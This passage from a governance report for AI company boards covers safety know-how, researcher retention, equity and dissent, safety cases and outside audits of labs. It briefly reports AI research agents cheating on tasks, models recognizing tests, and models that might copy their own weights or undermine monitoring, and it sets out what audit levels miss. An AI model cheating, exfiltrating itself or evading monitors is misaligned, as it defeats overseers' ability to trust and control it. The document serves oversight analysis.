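Still, the study gives some reason to think that losing a person with good ideas matters less than it did. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. Written records also seem to help these agents far more than they helped the laser builders. Each attempt began in a fresh session with a file of notes from earlier ones. The score fell by about six percentage points when the researchers stopped agents from reading one another's findings, and by almost nine when they removed the initial literature survey. Each of those comparisons rests on a single run, so the exact figures don't mean much.

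The agents relied on people for something more basic, the choice of the ten faults and the tests that measured them. As the paper acknowledges, its results provide little evidence about research in which good answers are hard to tell from bad ones, and knowing which test to distrust is that kind of problem.

If know-how moves into models, companies will lose it in different ways than they do now. A model's skill is like a person's tacit knowledge in that nobody can write it down in full, but anyone with the weights can copy it, which isn't possible with a person's. Someone who stole the weights of a good automated researcher would therefore also get its research skill.

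A company that relies on AI models for safety research could also lose access to them when it most needs them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused work by its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It gave safety and alignment research priority in the move to more secure systems, Help Net Security reports. During such a pause, a developer that had handed most of its safety research to models would have to investigate them with whatever skills its staff had kept. The exercise with absent experts is therefore worth repeating with the models switched off.

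Hidden mistakes are a greater danger. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, though some disguised a forbidden step. The count includes only the cheating that monitoring caught, and the agents were not trying especially hard to avoid detection.

Research can also go wrong without any cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could produce a convincing safety assessment with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The company would then release a dangerous model, believing it was safe. If junior researchers no longer run experiments themselves, fewer of them will develop the judgement needed to catch such errors. A board would not see this in the usual figures, since headcount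 could stay level while the number of completed experiments rose.

### Writing down the reasons

Companies can preserve more of what their researchers know if they record arguments as well as scores. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

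Suppose a model scores 12% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and the company's limit is 20%. A new employee can learn very little from the result alone. A safety case would record why the limit is 20%, why the testers believe the model showed its full ability, and what they assumed about the people who might misuse it. If a later model can recognize tests, the employee can see which part of the argument no longer holds, even if everyone who wrote it has left.

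OpenAI said on 18 November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. It is unclear how strict this is in practice. Less than two months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the company had called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI also said in the November post that the board's safety committee "may" oversee the resulting decisions, so it is unclear whether the directors will read the safety cases.

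A safety case can also be a polished account of reasoning that nobody followed. The people who write it usually want the model to be released, and they will write it to persuade. The agents in Anthropic's study had to describe each method and their reasons for trying it before they saw any result, and they could not change the description afterwards. A company could similarly ask its staff to record, before a test, which result would make them oppose a release.

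Even a thorough document will leave something out. Collins mentions an unusually detailed article on building one of the lasers, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that decided to follow it first telephoned the authors, then chose a different material for the electrodes. To check for such gaps, a safety committee could give a year-old safety case to a researcher who didn't help write it and ask her which assumptions no longer hold. If she has to ask the author, the company should add his answer to the file while he still works there.

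## Can a board keep researchers without buying their silence?

Companies can write down only part of what their safety researchers know, so they also spend heavily on keeping the researchers. Much of that spending is on shares and bonuses that researchers lose if they leave too soon. They may also fear losing them if they criticize the company, so low turnover can reflect loyalty or caution.

### Who counts the leavers

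No developer appears to publish a retention rate for its safety staff. Outsiders have to rely on firms that piece together careers from public information, and those firms' rates cover employees or technical staff in general.

The most quoted retention rates come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose software tracks more than 650 million professionals. It estimated that Anthropic kept 80% of its recruits for two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the estimate covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023. Fortune (2025) describes them as people hired over the last two years, but most of those people could not yet have stayed for two years. The Pragmatic Engineer also repeats the rates, so several articles rest on one investor's estimate. Anthropic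 was small at the time, and if it had hired 150 people in that period (an invented figure), its lead of two percentage points over DeepMind would equal three people.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a newer count by Zeki Data, a British data company. In August 2026 Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at 10 companies, leaving out managers and executives. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's hires per departure fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

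These ratios depend on growth as much as on retention. A company with 1,000 researchers that loses 100 in a year has a ratio of 22 if it hires 2,200 people and 2 if it hires 200. Zeki also estimates that research and engineering headcount has grown by 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. Combined with the ratios, these growth rates imply that for every 100 people at the start of a year, about 7 left Anthropic and 21 left OpenAI. These are rough estimates, because the growth rates seem to be averages over several years, but they suggest that Anthropic's advantage is real but smaller than the ratios imply.

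According to Zeki, specialists in large language models and related systems made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months but only 15.6% of those who joined. Zeki calls this a net loss, but DeepMind may still have gained more of these specialists than it lost. If two people joined for each one who left, it would have gained about 31 specialists for every 19 it lost.

SignalFire and Zeki's published figures don't include a retention rate for xAI. The best public evidence on retention there is still that at least half of the founders have left.

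Fast growth also makes a company's overall retention look better. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it filed to go public, up from about 1,000 in November 2024, according to Sukheja, in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*. At least four in five had therefore worked there for less than two years, and many had been there too briefly to become unhappy.

### How an average hides a lost team

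Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama model had 14 authors, and only three still worked at the company by the summer of 2025, TechRepublic reports. That is a retention rate of 21%, compared with SignalFire's estimate of 64% for the whole company. DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, named 29 authors, 13 of whom have left. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had moved most of the paper's authors to other work within a year, so even some who stayed no longer use the same skills. Famous authors attract more offers than their colleagues, but so does anyone with a scarce skill.

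Suppose three people know how to interpret a critical safety test, and each has a 20% chance of leaving within a year. If they decide independently, there is a 49% chance that at least one leaves (1 − 0.8³) and only a 0.8% chance that all three do (0.2³). If there is also a 10% chance that they leave together, perhaps to start a company, the chance of losing all three rises to about 11% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008).

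Part of that rise occurs because the joint risk makes each person more likely to leave. But suppose the joint departure replaces some individual departures, so that each person's chance of leaving stays at 20%. The chance of losing all three is still about 10%, while the chance of losing at least one falls from 49% to 37%. Average retention is 80% with or without the joint risk, so a director who sees only the average cannot tell that the company has about a 10% chance of losing the skill altogether.

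Joint departures are common enough to plan for. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. In August Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, and three other senior researchers left to start Discovery Loop. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, Anthropic would take back the special class of shares held by its founders and other employees if too few founders remained.

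A board can lower the risk by having a fourth person learn the test, preferably someone outside the group of friends. It can also avoid giving three experts large awards that all finish vesting in the same month, since they might then leave together.

### What holds people, and who approves it

A typical share grant vests over four years while the employee stays. Often nothing vests in the first few months, a waiting period known as a cliff. The table lists the main retention tools. They do not normally need a safety committee's approval.

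| Tool | Who usually approves it | How it may affect candour |
|---|---|---|
| Share grants and vesting | The board or its pay committee, which may let managers make individual grants within limits | Critics risk their unvested shares if managers dismiss them |
| Retention bonuses | The pay committee for executives, and managers within a budget for others | Similar, with a fixed date after which people are freer |
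| Sales of private shares | The board | Cash makes people more independent, unless the company can exclude critics |
| Notice periods and paid leave | Managers, through employment contracts | Leavers may stay under a duty of loyalty for months |
| Trade secret suits | Executives and company lawyers, with the board involved in large cases | A broad claim can frighten people who have taken nothing |

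In the summer of 2025, Meta offered researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and reportedly more than a billion in at least one case, to join its Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg often made the offers himself, according to OODA Loop. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei refused to match them. He argued that a person Zuckerberg happened to pick should not earn ten times more than an equally skilled colleague. At least two Anthropic engineers reportedly accepted Meta's offers, while Amodei said others would not even talk to Zuckerberg. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI.

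In August 2025, OpenAI reportedly gave about 1,000 researchers and engineers special awards, worth millions of dollars for some, to be paid quarterly over two years. On that schedule, the payments would end for all of them in the summer of 2027. OpenAI also cut its vesting cliff from 12 months to six in 2025, and had reportedly dropped it by the end of the year. The change was meant to attract recruits, but it also makes it easier for new employees to speak up about something alarming, because they no longer have to keep quiet for months to avoid leaving with no equity.

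Private sales let employees sell their shares for cash without resigning. OpenAI completed a $6.6 billion sale in October 2025 at a valuation of about $500 billion, according to tportal's *AI div spreman za izlazak na burzu?*. Earlier that year, Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares held by people with at least two years' service, capped at $2 million each. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* notes that former employees could also take part. This matters because, under OpenAI's 2024 exit terms, former employees who criticized the company could fear being excluded from such sales.

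### Why London contracts differ from Californian ones

A non-compete clause bars employees from working for a rival for a period after they leave. California has refused to enforce such clauses against employees since 1872, because its legislators put people's freedom to earn a living above employers' wish to keep staff. In 2008 the state's supreme court rejected an exception for narrow restrictions, and since 2024 another law has covered contracts signed in other states. The main exception allows the buyer of a business to require the seller not to compete.

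English judges also presume that a restraint on someone's trade is void, but they will enforce one that protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than reasonably necessary. An employer that wants to stop a researcher from joining a rival for a year has to show why six months would not be enough. In 2023 the British government proposed limiting non-competes to three months but never enacted the limit.

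Business Insider reported in April 2025 that London-based DeepMind had non-competes of up to a year for some of its British staff, and kept paying them during that time. Paid leave is kinder than an unpaid ban, and because the field changes within months, a researcher's knowledge can also be out of date before a rival gets it. For a safety researcher the leave is a waste, since nobody benefits when she spends a year testing no models. A board could exempt safety staff who move to a government institute, a nonprofit or a safety team elsewhere. The company would lose little if they still had to keep its trade secrets.

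Trade secret law applies in both places. It lets a company sue people who take or use confidential information, but not people who only take their general skills to a new employer. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, whom it accused of copying confidential files before moving to OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging a campaign to obtain xAI's secrets by hiring its staff. A federal judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 but let xAI file a new version, because xAI had alleged misconduct by departing employees but not enough by OpenAI itself. Apple has brought a similar suit, alleging that OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work, used internal Apple codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates, Axios reports.

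Trade-secret suits protect files better than know-how. A company can show a judge the download log for 10,000 documents, but it can hardly show which part of a researcher's judgement belongs to the company. US law also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Before approving a suit against a former safety researcher, directors should check whether she had warned them about anything, because her former colleagues will notice if the suit followed a warning.

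### Hiring the leaders and licensing the technology

A buyer can also hire a company's leaders and many of its researchers, pay for a licence to its technology, and leave the company itself behind. The three best-known cases are these, with prices from press reports:

- In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its staff of about 70. It paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence.
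- In August 2024 Google rehired the founders of Character.AI, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, with about a fifth of its staff. The deal was worth about $2.7 billion.
- In July 2025 Google hired the chief executive of Windsurf, which makes coding software, and some of its researchers for about $2.4 billion, after a planned sale to OpenAI fell through. Within days another company, Cognition, bought what was left.

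Such a deal is quicker than a takeover. A merger would usually need a shareholder vote and, at this size, a filing with competition regulators. A licence that lets the seller keep using its own technology may need neither. However, Britain's competition authority decided it could review the Inflection deal as a merger, and cleared it.

The selling board is in a weak position because the people it most needs can leave without its consent, and in California it can't hold them to a non-compete. It can still refuse to grant the licence, which gives it some power over the price and how the money is shared between investors, staff who leave and staff who stay. The founders who would normally advise the board are negotiating their own pay with the buyer, so directors without a job offer should run the talks.

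Boards also have to protect what remains of the company after such a deal. It still has its weights, customers and legal liabilities, but may have lost the people who understood the safety tests. In October 2024, two months after the Character.AI deal, a mother sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbots. People who leave in such a deal may therefore still face claims over their earlier work. A careful board would require the buyer to lend back named experts for some months and would ask, before signing, who could still shut down or repair the product the next day.

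A company can pay a lot to hire a researcher and still lose them. Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after Google paid to get him back.

### Unvested shares and the price of a warning

Suppose a researcher has $4 million of unvested shares that vest evenly over four years, or $250,000 for each quarter she keeps her job. Employers in California can generally dismiss people without giving a reason. If she publicly criticizes a launch and loses her job, she loses her remaining unvested shares unless she can prove unlawful retaliation. She therefore has a financial reason to stay silent, even if the company never threatens her and her contract doesn't mention silence.

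Jacob Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic. He announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. He had worked there for four months and would have received his first shares after six, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. Mills points out that earlier critics, particularly at Google, had resigned after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

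Coxon's OpenAI shares complicate his case. He had spent three years at the company and still owned shares in it, which in November he called "blood money" while admitting that he liked money. After people mocked him, he promised to give the shares' whole value to AI safety organizations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but feared what competition would make it do later. His warning was therefore about the direction of the industry, which a director could not have learned from an incident log.

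Some researchers speak out and stay. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, recounts that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, considers this resignation different from earlier ones because key employees endorsed the warning while still at the company. Hubinger's reply is good evidence that Anthropic tolerates dissent from a well-known team leader. But a recruit two months away from vesting her first shares may see Coxon lose his and conclude that speaking out is too risky for her.

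DeepMind's experience suggests that letting researchers publish candidly can help a company keep them. In 2025 it tightened its review of research papers and embargoed some of them for six months. According to the Financial Times, the new rules made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind said that it remained committed to publishing. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, points out that DeepMind's record on hiring and departures worsened over the same period. Staff also told Nolan about low morale, rivals' pay and the push to build products, so the publication rules can't fully explain the decline. Still, letting researchers publish costs much less than a retention bonus, and it gives directors another way to learn about weaknesses.

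### What Anthropic's listing changes

A stock market listing should make employees more independent. The Week's *Anthropic: The ‘responsible’ AI company?* reports that nearly all of Anthropic's employees are now millionaires, though most still hold much of the money in shares. They could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first quarterly results. Most other holdings are locked up for up to 180 days, and the founders' for up to a year, according to The Tech Portal.

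After the early sales, most employees must sell through plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that many of them must wait 60 days between adopting a plan and selling, twice the legal minimum. Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans* explains that listed companies more often let ordinary staff sell during fixed periods after each set of results.

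Plans that schedule employees' share sales in advance could make people inside the company more open with one another. An executive can tell a team about a security failure with less worry that somebody will respond by selling shares. But the plans could also delay warnings to the public. An employee whose sale is seven weeks away has a reason to wait until then before saying anything that might lower the share price, and she may have another sale planned after that.

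There is little evidence yet. On 26 November, a week after the listing, Shaya Zarkesh published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). He had joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and resigned about three months before writing the letter. He objects that the company sets a very high bar for any decision that might make it fall behind. He says recent events made him feel he had to speak, without mentioning the share price. Because he resigned before the listing, his letter shows at most that a former employee was willing to criticize the company soon afterwards. A better test will come in mid-2027, when most employees will be free to sell their shares and any who had been waiting for their money can leave.

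The wait before a listing may also have changed who joined. Some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies went public, and a source told Axios that Amodei worried about people coming for the money rather than the mission. If he is right, some of Anthropic's low turnover before November came from people who were waiting for the listing.

### When a departure is no loss to safety

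When a safety researcher joins another developer, overall safety suffers little if she continues similar work with enough computing power and her old team can still run its tests. Suppose six people at one company can interpret a test and nobody at its rival can. If one of the six moves to the rival, five remain who can interpret the test, and the rival can now recognize a warning it would have missed. If she was the only expert, her move just shifts that ability from one company to the other, which is no improvement while both are releasing models.

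VKTR reports that Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher, moved from Anthropic to OpenAI early in 2026, so the AI safety field probably kept his skills. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned that February. In his resignation letter he said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Global News reports that he wanted to write and take a degree in poetry, so both Anthropic and the field lost his skills, at least for a time. In *Why I Left Anthropic* he says he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and had not expected so many people to read the letter.

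A researcher can also leave safety work but stay in the industry. Lilian Weng, who led safety research at OpenAI before co-founding the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, has reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI. OpenAI has regained a safety expert, but directors should count her as a safety researcher only if she does safety research.

### What a committee could ask for

Exit interviews are most useful when someone outside the management line, who could be an internal auditor or an outside firm, conducts them and sends the notes straight to the committee. Even then, people who need a reference or still own shares may soften their criticism, and they may not yet know what they think. Zarkesh writes that his views shifted a good deal during three months of conversations with people outside Anthropic, so an interview on his last day would have missed much of what he later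 published. A second interview after six months would capture more. Anonymity is hard to keep when one person leaves a team of six, and the interviewer should say so at the start.

Turnover by team would reveal a loss like that of the Llama authors. But teams are small, so one departure from a team of five is 20% turnover, and that person may have left only because their partner found a job in another city. Managers can also hide a loss by redrawing the teams or by saying they were glad to see the person go. The committee should count transfers out of safety work as departures. Its list of people who can run each critical test should also show when their largest awards finish vesting.

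The committee could also ask why people turn down job offers. Sukheja reports that Amodei tells recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to say so to the companies they rejected, and that he claims the other company almost always becomes more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. A board can learn from such messages, but a competitor may have prompted them, and candidates who chose a rival for the money may give a nobler reason. Candidates also know the company only from outside, so their answers are better evidence about its reputation than about what happens in its laboratories.

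None of these requests removes the fear of losing unvested shares. To address that fear, the board could require the committee's consent before anyone who has raised a safety concern in the past year loses shares through dismissal. Some employees would raise a concern because they expected to be fired for poor work, and the committee would have to review those cases too.

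## How much can outsiders verify?

A safety committee that distrusts a figure can order managers to produce the records behind it. Investors, customers and the public have to rely on what the company publishes or on an assessor it has let in. A developer can also lose these assets without leaving a gap in anyone's records, a problem that financial auditors mostly avoid and that even generous access doesn't solve.

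### No bank to write to

A financial auditor can check how much cash a company has by asking its bank. Auditors approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years. The company collapsed in 2020 after two banks in the Philippines exposed its fraud by saying they did not hold the €1.9 billion it had reported there.

Tax records and public profiles show outsiders which researchers work where. Safety know-how has no outside record. No outsider keeps a record of a developer's weights comparable to those for researchers. The nearest substitute is an internet provider's count of the data leaving a building, which would not show what the data contained or whether someone had carried out a copy on a disk.

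Accountants also have detailed rules on matters such as when a sale counts as revenue. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team at OpenAI, and 47 co-authors have proposed a system of audits for AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) says that there are not yet agreed criteria detailed enough for such audits. Two competent assessors could therefore read the same logs and disagree about whether a company is secure.

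Even with better standards, the main difficulty is that no test can prove that nobody has copied a model. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has stolen a model, and that the company's logs would reveal 60% of thefts. If a thorough search of the logs finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4% (0.1 × 0.4 ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9)). An intelligence service might leave traces only 10% of the time, in which case a clean search would lower the chance only to about 9%. These figures are invented, and a real assessor would struggle to find real ones because nobody can count the thefts that logs miss.

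A simulated theft can show only that a control worked at the time of the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an assessor can be right about what she examined and still wrong about the company. She might test a well-guarded product while the storage behind it is exposed, or miss a custom model whose weights are stored in a customer's data centre. An engineer might also change a setting after she leaves.

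Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditors have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud. Auditors offer only "reasonable assurance" that accounts are right, but much of the public believes an audit rules out fraud.

### What public ratings measure

Most outsiders never meet an assessor, so they may turn to published ratings. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which experts grade developers, mainly using public documents and the companies' own answers to a questionnaire. In its answers for the 2025 edition, published in the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the outsiders that had tested its o3 model before release. An outsider could check that with the three organizations, but for many answers about a company's internal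 practices, there is no third party to ask.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores developers on transparency. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* includes a point for disclosing the name of the program that collects web pages for training and how a website can opt out. This helps website owners, but a company can earn the point without anyone checking that opting out works.

Published policies are weak evidence of practice because writing a policy takes much less effort than carrying it out. A rating based on documents would have given OpenAI credit for promising its Superalignment team a share of its computing power, though the team reportedly never received that share. Such a rating could also place a careful company with a short policy below a careless company with a well-written one.

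Specific policies give assessors something to check. Brundage and colleagues complain that developers' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify. An assessor could quickly disprove a claim such as "At most 40 people can copy the weights" if it were false.

METR has tried a method that falls between a rating and an audit. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and information about how they monitored AI inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each developer and then a public one. The developers decided which confidential facts METR could publish, so readers know that an outsider has seen the evidence but cannot tell what the public report omits.

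### Four levels of assurance

Brundage now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI launched in January 2026 with the audit proposal as its founding framework. Some of his co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain influence and probably more work if developers adopted the proposal.

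The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much a reader can rely on an audit. Auditors working at a high AAL could still conclude that a company is unsafe.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor can establish | What an auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and paperwork | Gaps between paperwork and practice; anything the company hides |
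| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inside of models, samples of training logs, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across the company | Carelessness, selective reporting of test results, basic security failures | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, safety-related internal messages, and the right to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered chips |
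| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that no one has thought of |

Auditors at AAL-1 rely largely on what the company tells them. At AAL-2 they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but they still assume that their samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They think AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if somebody soon invests heavily in the necessary tools.

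A shortage of qualified people limits outside audits more than money does. In January 2026 the specialist evaluators, including government institutes, probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. An AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These estimates are very uncertain, but Anthropic could pay for any of these audits with a day's revenue.

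The levels are better designed for finding hidden projects than for detecting the theft of files. A secret training run uses many chips for weeks, so an auditor who accounts for all of the company's computing power should notice it. A thief needs the company's network for only a few hours or days and then uses someone else's chips. Even at AAL-4, the plan includes rewards for whistleblowers who reveal a theft, which suggests that it does not rely on instruments alone to catch one.

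### OpenAI's four assessors

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested nearly finished models shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessment to cover evaluations of frontier models, not of the company developing them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo adds that a model may recognize that it is being tested, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

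An embedded assessor works inside the developer under agreed terms, with continuing access. Dario Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 to let such assessors into Anthropic, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November, the day California sued it. The table draws on OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi and summarized in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

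| Assessor | Subject | Announced duration | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months | Selected models and training data, monitoring systems, behaviour they flagged, approved staff; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results | No figure in these accounts | Saved versions of the model from that run, records of what it did, and monitoring records |
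| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, test results, safety case documents, some researchers; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | No figure in these accounts | Internal models and systems; findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

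METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not settled its scope. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

None of the four announced assignments is about theft of weights, loss of know-how or staff turnover, though the assessors might still come across evidence of all three. Apollo would be looking for behaviour such as a model trying to copy its own weights out of the company, and Transluce might find that nobody can explain an old test. But the assignments would not cover an engineer who carried the weights out on a disk, or a safety team that resigned within a month.

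The agreements also fall short of AAL-2. Apollo will spend long enough at OpenAI and see some of the relevant records, but only to answer four questions about whether models undermine control. An AAL-2 auditor would also read the company's decision records and interview people in security, policy and product teams.

### Who may speak, and what Apollo may publish

Apollo Research has published the clearest terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six embedded at OpenAI, a large commitment for an organization that had an estimated 15 to 20 staff in January. OpenAI chooses which employees the team may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property,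 but not merely because it is unfavourable.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions. Apollo can then tell readers how the removals affect those conclusions. It cannot publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the findings.

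Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody reads a certain alarm at weekends. If Apollo obtains logs showing repeated unanswered weekend alerts, it has its own evidence and can publish, subject to redaction. If it never gets those logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, readers will learn that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but probably not what it was. The rule has a fair purpose, since employees can be mistaken or repeat gossip. But it also gives OpenAI a say over claims that only its staff can support, which include much of what matters about safety know-how.

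These terms are still better than those of an earlier trial, because Apollo has the right to describe the limits of its work. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws they found in the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

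### The promise of "employee-like access"

Altman promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read staff messages on Slack. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

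OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, apparently over how they had shared information with outside collaborators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why that was necessary after Altman's promise. All three have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support their complaint.

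Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to talk to staff not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

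The phrase "employee-like" was always loose, since no sensible developer lets every employee read every file. But Apollo's team, unlike an ordinary employee, must tell the company before asking its staff what is going wrong. This approval rule will discourage the people assessors most need to hear from. California's law protects employees who report a danger to certain recipients, but outside assessors are not among them, so a worried engineer might be safer writing to the attorney general. OpenAI has begun useful research projects, but it has not yet kept Altman's promise.

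### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic promised broader access than OpenAI but chose a less independent assessor. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, announced that evaluators from the consulting company Accenture would work inside Anthropic with access "comparable to an employee's". They would watch models in training, follow decisions about them, speak directly to employees and verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Their work would cover the subject Mowshowitz finds missing at OpenAI, and it could extend to security and staffing. But Anthropic said many details remained unsettled, so the two companies' terms cannot yet be compared. It is also unclear from the announcement whether Accenture may publish a finding that Anthropic dislikes.

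Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Accenture already had a commercial alliance with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to help large companies adopt Claude. An evaluator who finds a serious fault in Claude might therefore make it harder for colleagues to sell services based on the model.

On the day Anthropic announced its choice of Accenture as a safety evaluator, more than 100 AI researchers, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on evaluators' independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions: AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business.

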